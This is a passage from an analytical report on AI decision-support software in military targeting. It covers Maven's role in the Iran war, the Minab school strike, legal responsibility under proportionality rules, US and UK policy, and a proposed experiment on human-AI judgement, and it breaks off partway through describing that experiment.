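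It is also unclear which AI model did what. In a sworn statement to a federal court, reported by Common Dreams, Stanley wrote that a version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, works within Maven. He credited it with enabling US forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, but named none of the targets. "Enabling" a strike could mean proposing the target or only summarising a report about it. Stanley also had a reason to stress the model's importance, because he made the statement in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre and argued that limits on the centre's power supply would harm the military.

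### How fast is too fast?

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A commentary in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision, which assumes that one team decides on all the targets, one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each decision. Planners had also chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began.

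The average pace was slower too. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. Airwars reports a different kind of figure, a capacity for sorting candidate targets, most of which may never be attacked. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets".

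A better indication of haste comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the campaign's worst known mistake. They told the Los Angeles Times that in past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how each fit the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The work may have been largely clerical, but people who spend hours compiling a list by hand have more chances to notice that a building looks wrong.

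### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but there has been no final count. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports Iranian claims as high as 180, along with an Iranian-American journalist's objection that the numbers came only from sources close to the Iranian government.

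The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But within days, two American officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Officials with direct involvement in the internal investigation have since described it to the Los Angeles Times, without giving their names. In their account, many small failures led to the strike:

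- The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Builders had separated it from the base with walls and its own entrances, apparently by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
- An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
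- The database therefore still listed a Guard facility when staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. It came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the targets.
- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team, which staff cuts had reduced from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

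The official report remains unpublished. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation, and officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been almost complete for months. In July, CNN reported that the military was delaying an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Both accounts can be true if that review is separate from the investigation. In October, people familiar with the plans said the Pentagon would hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, wrote that the causes had still not been given.

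### Has anyone established a role for AI?

Officials have published no finding that AI contributed to the strike on the school, and the unofficial accounts have changed over the year. Klare reports that in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". In May, Lyngaas reported that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. By September, officials involved in the investigation were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Straits Times attributes the same finding to a Bloomberg News investigation, but its account closely matches the one in the Los Angeles Times, so the two probably rest on the same reporting and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

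Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

Palantir's denial and the officials' allegation are compatible. The officials say that people had put an old mistake into the system and that some of the staff expected the system to catch it. They don't claim that Maven itself mistook a school for a barracks. Palantir says that catching such mistakes was never the software's job. If both are right, some of the staff were relying on the system for a check it wasn't performing. In the kind of table that Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose for dividing up work, the task of checking whether the intelligence was out of date would have been assigned to no one.

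This is a failure of the team even if every part of the software worked as designed. It also fits the earlier definition of badly calibrated trust, since staff relied on Maven for something it had never shown it could do. A system that combines more than 150 sources of data might well seem able to notice when two of them disagree, but the officials couldn't explain where the staff's expectation came from.

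The Minab strike also supports the case for better software. Evidence that the building was a school had been visible in satellite images for years, and comparing old records with new images is tedious work that suits a machine. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how far to rely on these functions without knowing how many anomalies they missed. The Intercept (2026) also cites a report, which mentions Maven specifically, that the US military has increased its use of AI both for targeting and for reducing civilian harm.

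### Which rule failed at Minab?

In findings published in September, United Nations investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound, as Gulf News reports. Because the school itself was the target, the strike was first a failure of distinction and precautions. Proportionality would have been the main question if the missiles had been aimed at the compound and the blast had reached the classrooms.

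The UN investigators classified the US strike as an indiscriminate attack and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, in their view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

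The investigators also wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times described an outdated entry for a military facility. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Confirming that a commander is present requires fresh surveillance, possibly less than an hour old, while the site's change from base to school could have been confirmed at any time in the preceding years.

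A proportionality assessment would probably not have prevented the strike. Staff who believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy would have expected a considerable military advantage and few civilian deaths, so even a careful commander who judged perfectly what is excessive could have approved it. Counting the civilians inside as part of the harm estimate might still have exposed the error about the target, because anyone watching the building on a school day would have seen children arriving.

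The campaign as a whole does raise a question of proportionality. In the advocacy article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that the law can't account for the accumulated harm from AI-assisted targeting because it requires an assessment for each strike. This claim is probably too broad, since related strikes may count as one concerted attack. But the problem of the hundred tank strikes is no longer hypothetical. Even one expected civilian death per strike would add up to 13,000 expected deaths across 13,000 targets.

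### A car in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. It sent his family a letter of condolence.

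Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers are consistent only if "no indication" means that nobody had recorded any use of AI. That is quite likely, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

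For the same reason, nobody can tell which part of the judgement failed. If the car was a lawful target, al-Rawi's death was incidental harm, and the questions are whether the staff knew that people were nearby and whether they could have waited. If a program wrongly marked the car as a militia vehicle, the failure was one of distinction. Airwars notes that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq, which makes such an error plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

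Records may have improved since then. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the label stays with the target's file up to the strike, a later investigator can see that AI was involved. The label wouldn't show whether anyone had relied on the AI's output or checked it.

### Why the reports can't settle the comparison

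These cases are good evidence of risk, because one well-described failure is enough to show that something can go wrong outside a laboratory. The reports describe at least two such problems. In one, an officer approves names without adding anything, and in another, staff expect a check that nobody performs. An armed force that uses similar software should look for the same problems in its own headquarters without waiting for statistics.

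Whether people judge better or worse with software than alone is a separate question that requires a comparison. The error about the school in Minab was years old when staff entered it into Maven. Staff with paper maps and the same database might have struck the same building. With hours instead of minutes to prepare the list, one of them might also have looked at a recent photograph. Nothing published so far makes either outcome much more likely than the other. People do make such mistakes in slower operations. In August 2021, a single American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, according to the Los Angeles Times.

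Other things also changed before the war with Iran: staff had less time, the civilian-harm team had almost disappeared, and the opening attack was enormous. Even if errors became more common, it would be hard to say how much of the increase came from the software. Some of these changes may be connected, since a government that trusts its software may feel freer to cut the staff who check targets.

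The number of known disasters is also a poor guide, because it depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an unaided staff attacks 2,000 targets and misidentifies one in 500, while a staff with software attacks 13,000 and misidentifies one in 1,000. The second staff has half the error rate but hits 13 wrong targets, compared with 4 for the first. Journalists would find more destroyed schools in the second campaign, and it would have done more harm to people who should never have been targets, but they would be wrong to conclude that the staff had identified each target less carefully.

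Successes are also less visible than failures. If a program warns that families have returned to a building and the commander cancels the strike, there is no damage for reporters to document, and the armed forces seldom publish such cases. When they do, outsiders cannot check how typical the cases are. A fair comparison would first have to separate attacks that relied on AI from those that didn't, and it would also have to include cancelled strikes. Central Command says it cannot determine whether the strike that killed al-Rawi relied on AI.

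## Who answers for the judgement, and what do the rules demand?

Poor records make it hard to find out why a strike went wrong, but they do not release anyone from responsibility for it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that people and states remain legally responsible for attacks planned with AI, although opaque programs make it harder to establish who did what. The responsibility of a commander who followed an AI recommendation depends largely on whether following it was reasonable.

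### Following a recommendation

In the policy note *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) doubts that commanders who depend on decision-support software will keep meeting the reasonable commander standard. In her view, a reasonable commander interprets ambiguous reports, considers what the enemy intends and adapts when the situation changes. Dorsey thinks software can't do these things, and that relying on it leaves commanders less room to do them themselves.

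Dorsey describes the danger of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an external aid. When a program answers within seconds, a commander may assume that its answer accounts for everything relevant. In the apartment case, the commander might assume that the estimate of 8 deaths allows for a collapse of the upper floors, when the program has modelled only the blast. Drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, she adds that proportionality assessments are difficult on purpose because so much is at stake.

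She overstates the limits of software when she writes that deterministic data processing allows no uncertainty. A program can easily report a range, such as 3 to 20 deaths. Her argument shows that commanders may stop thinking, but not that every commander who accepts a recommendation has done so. Accepting a well-tested estimate after comparing it with the live video seems a reasonable use of information.

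A commander who approves the strike without looking is in a weaker legal position, even if any reasonable commander would have approved it too. The strike may well be proportionate on the available information. But the attacker has a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a twenty-second glance at a name will rarely fulfil it.

### Ignoring a better estimate

Meerveld and colleagues (2023), whom Dorsey cites, express the opposing view in their title, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. The legal argument for this view starts from the same standard. If a commander must make reasonable use of the available information, that includes a program's warning.

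Suppose that in 100 earlier strikes on apartment buildings, the program's estimates differed from the actual toll by 2 deaths on average, and the staff's estimates by 6. The program now estimates 13 deaths, but the commander approves the strike on the staff's estimate of 8 because the commander generally dislikes computers. A reviewer could fairly ask why the commander preferred the less accurate method, since disliking computers is not a reason to think fewer people are in this building.

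Under this argument, the commander must consider the estimate but need not follow it. For example, a commander who has just watched ten residents leave through the back door has a good reason to depart from it. The argument applies only to estimates that somebody can check against outcomes, not to a program's assessment of what is excessive.

It could also lead commanders to accept bad recommendations because accepting is easier to defend. A force should therefore ask commanders for a short reason both when they accept a recommendation and when they refuse one.

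### What the commander needs to know

In the apartment case, the commander doesn't need to understand the program's code, but does need to know how it arrived at 13 deaths. Suppose a camera at the front door counted 12 more people going in than coming out, so the program raised the number of people at home from 20 to 32. If the bomb kills 40 per cent of them, the estimate is 12.8 deaths, or about 13.

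The program has no camera on the back door. If ten people left that way, 22 remain and the estimate falls to about 9. An officer who can see the yard could correct the count within minutes, but only if somebody has told the staff about the missing camera.

The commander also needs an error rate for conditions like these. Suppose nine in ten of the program's warnings have proved right by day but only six in ten after dark. If two thirds of the warnings came by day, eight in ten were right overall, a figure that would give the commander too much confidence this evening.

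An estimate that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high. The commander should therefore demand more evidence before relying on an estimate of 3 than on one of 13, unless waiting would itself cause deaths.

Often nobody will have measured the estimate's error. The commander should then treat it as an untested opinion and look for an independent count, use the upper end of the range, or wait. Soldiers under fire may be unable to do any of this, and the law takes account of what was feasible for them. The officials who bought the program had months to test it, so they have much less excuse.

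### The commander, the state and the developer

A person can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no company is, and a state can be responsible even if no individual is. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who honestly believed a careless estimate of 8 would probably lack that knowledge. One who knew that the program left armed shopkeepers out of the civilian count, and used its figure anyway, would have a much weaker defence. Bypassing warnings about outdated intelligence would weaken a defence in the same way. Just Security relays reporting that commanders did this before the strike on the school in Minab and, if that is true, they can't simply blame the database.

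Senior officers can also be guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A program can't commit one, so officers don't become criminally responsible for its errors on this basis.

The state's responsibility is broader. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state also chose the software, trained the staff and decided how much time they had. If several people each assumed somebody else was checking the data, it makes more sense to hold the state responsible than to search for one guilty officer.

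Developers are harder to hold legally responsible. The law of armed conflict binds the parties to a conflict and the individuals who fight or assist in it, and a company that sells estimation software is not normally a party. An employee who knowingly helps with a war crime may be criminally liable, but an ordinary programming error falls under contract and liability law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against claims over design defects. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

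The last condition suggests a sensible division of responsibility. A developer that knows its program underestimates deaths in concrete towers and tells nobody should answer for that. If the developer has clearly warned the armed force, the force should answer for using the program for such buildings anyway.

### American policy on weapons and software

The main American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

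The directive is about weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly cover software that only advises. It would apply to a munition that found and attacked the command post by itself, but probably not to a program that recommended forty such attacks an hour to a commander, even though the program might influence far more deaths. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill supports this reading because, according to Just Security, it would require an updated directive that also covers AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force.

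The directive may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already favoured fewer restrictions. Liang reports that on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reassess earlier restraints. When Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

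A government can reasonably favour "any lawful use", since it may not want a private company to decide how it fights. But the phrase adds no protection beyond the law itself, and the department usually makes the first judgement about what is lawful, so the quality of its legal advice and internal checks matters more.

### The inspector general's review

One of those checks is the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy, Instruction 3000.17, which covers harm from military operations in general, whether or not they involve AI. In 2022, the department launched an action plan to track, investigate and reduce such harm. Its inspector general reported on the plan's status in May 2026.

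According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the inspector general found that officials had proposed eliminating or sharply reducing major parts of the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction programme. In May 2025, the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

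Al Jazeera's Arabic-language account, based on The Intercept's reporting, adds that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's main objectives and had stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which also draws on The Intercept, says the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

Officials and critics disagree about what the cuts mean. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said the department was breaking the law. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the centre's harm assessments, called the report a whitewash that he said ignored a deliberate attempt to close the programme at once. The inspector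 general's finding is more cautious than either critic's claim, but it is still serious because the department relies on this policy to show that it protects civilians.

The cuts also affect how far commanders can rely on software. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Truthout names Maven and AskSage as tools that personnel use to assess the civilian environment. Such tools could be good at finding clinics and schools on a map, but without records of past harm, the remaining staff will struggle to tell which buildings the tools tend to miss. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, write that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

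### What Congress might require

In May and June 2026, several senators introduced bills on military AI. According to Just Security's comparison, Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to check a system's outputs against American and international law. It would also require tests with a realistic civilian presence and a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Mark Kelly's bill would require that records of targeting decisions be kept, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs.

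Naming a commander gives that person a strong reason to ask questions before a strike. It can also make them answer for choices others made, such as the program's default settings or the number of targets per hour. The requirement would be fairer if the commander could slow the work down or stop using the program.

Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. One condition is that the system's error rate must not exceed that of human operators doing similar work. This test is useful for telling a tank from a bus, but much less so for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, where there are no agreed right answers. González, a critic of the bill's wording, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined creates a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Klare,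 quoted in the same article, considered the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act includes parts of several bills. It drops Slotkin's waiver and requires commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They must be able to supervise a system, intervene and understand its operational context. Liang adds that the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and that the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If such records had existed in 2024, Central Command might have been able to say whether AI contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

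But none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system may harm civilians before the military uses it. The bills also focus on the final decision to use force and address little of the earlier work, such as target development. In the apartment case, the commander might have full authority to refuse the strike and still never learn that a program had misidentified a taxi office as a command post.

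These provisions were not yet law in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text. An act already in force for 2026 may help in the meantime. According to LawAI's commentary, it requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses. Such a framework could give commanders error rates if the assessments cover tasks such as counting residents.

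### Britain and the review of new weapons

British policy covers software more directly. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also sets ethical principles for all military AI, including responsibility, understanding and reliability. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, sets out how defence organisations should apply those principles and covers more than weapons. A program that estimates civilian deaths therefore falls within British AI policy even though a person makes the final decision.

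These policies will face a demanding test from the "digital targeting web" that the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 planned for 2027. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, shortening the time between finding a target and striking it. "Context-appropriate" involvement could mean an hour's deliberation over the apartment building or a few seconds against an incoming missile. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a commander has had too little time.

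Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This article binds Britain. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policies. Whether decision-support software needs such a review is less clear, because it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. Klonowska examines how these reviews apply to such software in an article that Dorsey cites. The case for reviewing it is strong if it changes how a force selects targets or estimates harm, because it then shapes the force's method of fighting.

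A review can't approve future strikes, because proportionality depends on the facts of each attack. But reviewers could find that the harm program treats armed men as fighters by default, or that it reports a single number where the evidence supports only a range. They would have to repeat the review after major changes, including a move from villages to a city.

### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its review conference in November 2026, states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be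 legally binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote.

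Even a strong instrument might not cover the software in the apartment case. Dorsey quotes a working definition from the experts' 2024 talks that is close to the ICRC's, so it excludes a system that only recommends strikes to a commander.

Dorsey therefore wants international discussions to include decision support. She wrote her note for a series published by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, though her views are not necessarily the commission's. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and it can advise states but can't bind them. The UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI more broadly, with a resolution in December 2024 and exchanges of views in June 2026. Decision support fits more naturally on that agenda, but the exchanges create no duties for a targeting staff.

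### Is existing law enough?

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. British governments have long considered that law sufficient. The proportionality rule applies whether a person or a neural network produces the estimate, so it doesn't need rewriting for each new technology. Rules specific to autonomous weapons could also become outdated quickly or discourage tools that would protect civilians. If the UN investigators are right about Minab, the strike there broke existing rules. Another treaty would have done little to protect the children there unless it had changed how staff checked their targets.

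The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want new limits on autonomous weapons. Both would prohibit those that target people, and the ICRC would also ban unpredictable ones and restrict the rest. Their proposals are mainly about weapons, but some of the reasoning also applies to decision support. The existing rules forbid commanders to cause excessive harm, but they don't specify how much testing a program needs, how much time a commander must have for each target or which records to keep. Courts could work out some of this case by case, but they would need evidence that armed forces often classify or never collect.

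The reasonable commander standard also gets weaker as commanders rely more on software. If most commanders accept a program's estimates without checking them, a defendant can argue that a reasonable commander would have done the same. Common practice doesn't make a careless act reasonable, but a court with no other benchmark may find it hard to reject the argument. National rules could supply that benchmark without changing the law on excessive harm, for example by requiring forces to measure each program's errors and report them to commanders. A commander who approved the evening strike without looking at those figures could then hardly claim to have made reasonable use of the available information.

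## Why are empirical case studies missing, and what would one need?

A limited search found no published study that observed people and a partly autonomous system assessing proportionality together, on real targets or in a realistic exercise. Some may exist, and armed forces may have run such studies without publishing them. Maathuis and Cools simulated a team instead of observing one. But military staffs now use software in war that proposes targets and munitions, so there are now real cases to study.

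### The nearest work

Between March and May 2024, Dutch and Australian researchers held two-hour interviews with twelve experts on meaningful human control. Only one came from the military, and the others worked in philosophy, human factors or engineering. The researchers used the repertory grid, a method from the psychology of personality in which the interviewer shows the expert three examples and asks how two are alike but differ from the third. The expert then rates every example on a scale based on the answer. The eight examples included a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone and a computer virus that its makers could not call back.

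The experts produced 156 such scales. The researchers grouped 111 of them under 17 shared headings, but no heading covered all twelve experts. On a measure of overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average pair of experts scored about 0.18. Some of the difference comes from the method, which asks people for their own words. Still, the experts applied "trust" and "team membership" to the same systems in noticeably different ways. If a case study asked officers whether they trusted a program, they would therefore understand the question in different ways, so it would be better to record what they did with the program's output.

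*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, comes closer to military practice. Schipper interviewed eleven people about autonomous weapons in the Dutch army, including four operational commanders, two legal advisers and a Ukrainian drone commander. The thesis applies the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid that crosses three periods (before, during and after deployment) with three layers (the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around them). Schipper concludes that the grid helps locate gaps in oversight but not work out how to fill them. The widest gap is during an attack, when nobody can independently monitor or correct a weapon that selects its own targets.

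One of Schipper's interviewees called the acceptance of collateral damage a human judgement and said a machine "simply cannot" make it. That is evidence of what officers believe. The Dutch army had not yet fielded such weapons, so the interviews mostly record expectations, as Schipper acknowledges.

Interviews, which Klonowska also used for *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, can reveal concerns that no outsider would think of, but they are weak evidence of what people routinely do. An analyst may sincerely say that she always rechecks the program's estimates when she rechecks only three in ten.

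Experiments have recorded behaviour, but on tasks other than proportionality assessment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft-identification experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answer after advice in 14 per cent of rounds, against 23 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have improved the cadets' calibration. But the cadets also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can see the answer have less reason to change it. Under either explanation, the gap is a reason not to use ordinary volunteers as substitutes for officers.

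*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and an AI agent worked more like a team. Sixty students and staff from a university, all current or former video gamers, worked with the agent through four rounds of simulated reconnaissance. They had to cooperate with it but didn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

### Tests of the machine alone

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is funding ways to test autonomous systems against ethical criteria. It called for proposals in January 2024 with *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme is meant to produce benchmarks and does not develop autonomous systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. The goal, according to DARPA's programme summary, *ASIMOV*, is to measure how ethically difficult a future use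 of autonomy would be and how ready a system is to perform in it.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales hold one of them, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025). In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a 1970s scale for rating how mature a technology is. He reports that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, so contracts from December 2024 would run until about the end of 2026.

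A scale of ethical difficulty would help in designing case studies, which need cases that are neither obvious nor impossibly hard. But the scale would depend on expert judgements, and experts disagree about strikes of middling difficulty. Even a high readiness score would describe only the system, while the errors that matter here may arise in the interaction between the system and its users.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark for large language models in military decisions. It measures how often the models choose civilian targets, how often they choose dual-use targets (objects that serve both civilians and the military), and how much civilian harm they tolerate. The civilian-target rate is easy to interpret because the law forbids attacking such targets, but the dual-use rate is harder because a power station that supplies a military base may be a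 lawful target. Even a model that never selected a school would be dangerous if headquarters staff expected it to notice that a building listed as a barracks in their database had become a school.

The main gaps in the published evidence are these:

| Question | Nearest evidence | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does advice change the weighing? | Cadets' answers to a dilemma about millions of lives | Experienced officers judging incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target |
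| Do staff notice a wrong harm estimate? | Quick identification of aircraft and symbols | Analysts checking an estimate against a target file |
| How accurate are harm estimates in war? | Conflicting statements by officials and analysts | Predicted and actual deaths for the same strikes |
| How does a whole staff divide up the checking? | A simulation, and unnamed officials' accounts of Minab | Observation of a staff at work |

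### Obstacles

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle. Schipper notes that the material most useful for judging oversight in practice, such as system designs, operating procedures and internal reviews, is often classified. An armed force can give access to researchers with security clearance, but it then controls what they publish and will release a flattering result more readily than an embarrassing one. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing their study design and planned measures before they see any data, so that readers would at least notice if a result were missing.

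Even a researcher with full access might find few useful records. Dutch commanders write an after-action report for every engagement, but Schipper's interviewees said that the quality varies and that a battle damage assessment doesn't always follow. Soldiers may also feel that an honest report betrays a comrade. After a Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq, the initial report listed collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate.

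That substitution can badly distort a study. Suppose that of 100 recorded strikes, 60 are known to have killed no civilians, 10 killed 30 civilians in total, and 30 have an unknown toll. The average over the known cases is 30/70, or 0.43 deaths per strike. If staff enter "none" for the unknown cases, the average falls to 0.30, and the force's estimates may look more cautious than they were.

Such reports are also about the attack and its effects. To study a team, researchers need to know what the program displayed, who saw it, what that person thought beforehand and whether anything changed. Software can log some of this automatically. Schipper points out that expendable munitions may destroy their own logs and that manufacturers may restrict access to data. Log destruction hardly affects a program running in a headquarters, but restricted access might, unless the contract gives the force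 ownership of the records.

Experts disagree about how much harm is excessive, so researchers also lack agreed correct answers for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The facts used in that weighing can have right answers, though, and researchers can plant an error in them. They can also check whether advice shifts a group's verdicts, which doesn't require deciding which verdict is correct.

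Outcome bias makes past strikes hard to use as test cases, and it may affect official reviews too. One of Schipper's interviewees described a type of unlawful attack in which, with the information "we have now", the force knows civilians were in the house and should never have attacked it. But the legal test depends on what the attackers could have known at the time. Researchers who use old cases would need files that exclude anything learned after the decision.

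A live trial would remove some of these difficulties, but it would be ethically unacceptable. Researchers would have to assign real strikes at random to staffs with and without the program. Nobody could justify giving a staff flawed advice about a real building, and withholding sound advice is hardly better. If the program estimates that 13 people will probably die and the researchers withhold that estimate from the commander, it is hard to argue that the attacker did everything feasible to spare civilians. The residents would bear most of the risk, and researchers could not ask for their consent.

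### A proposed experiment

The following study is a proposal. It uses an invented case, so it needs no secret data and endangers nobody.

Serving officers with targeting experience and military legal advisers would each receive a file on the apartment building. The file would describe the command post, the purpose of the strike and the option of waiting until late morning. It would also contain the occupancy error from the earlier example, with a population table listing 20 people at home and a recent surveillance note, two pages later, reporting 40. With the same bomb as before, participants would expect 8 deaths if they relied on the table and 16 if they used the note.

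Researchers would assign participants at random to one of three conditions:

- **No advice:** the participant gets only the file.
- **Sound advice:** a program estimates 16 deaths and cites the surveillance note.
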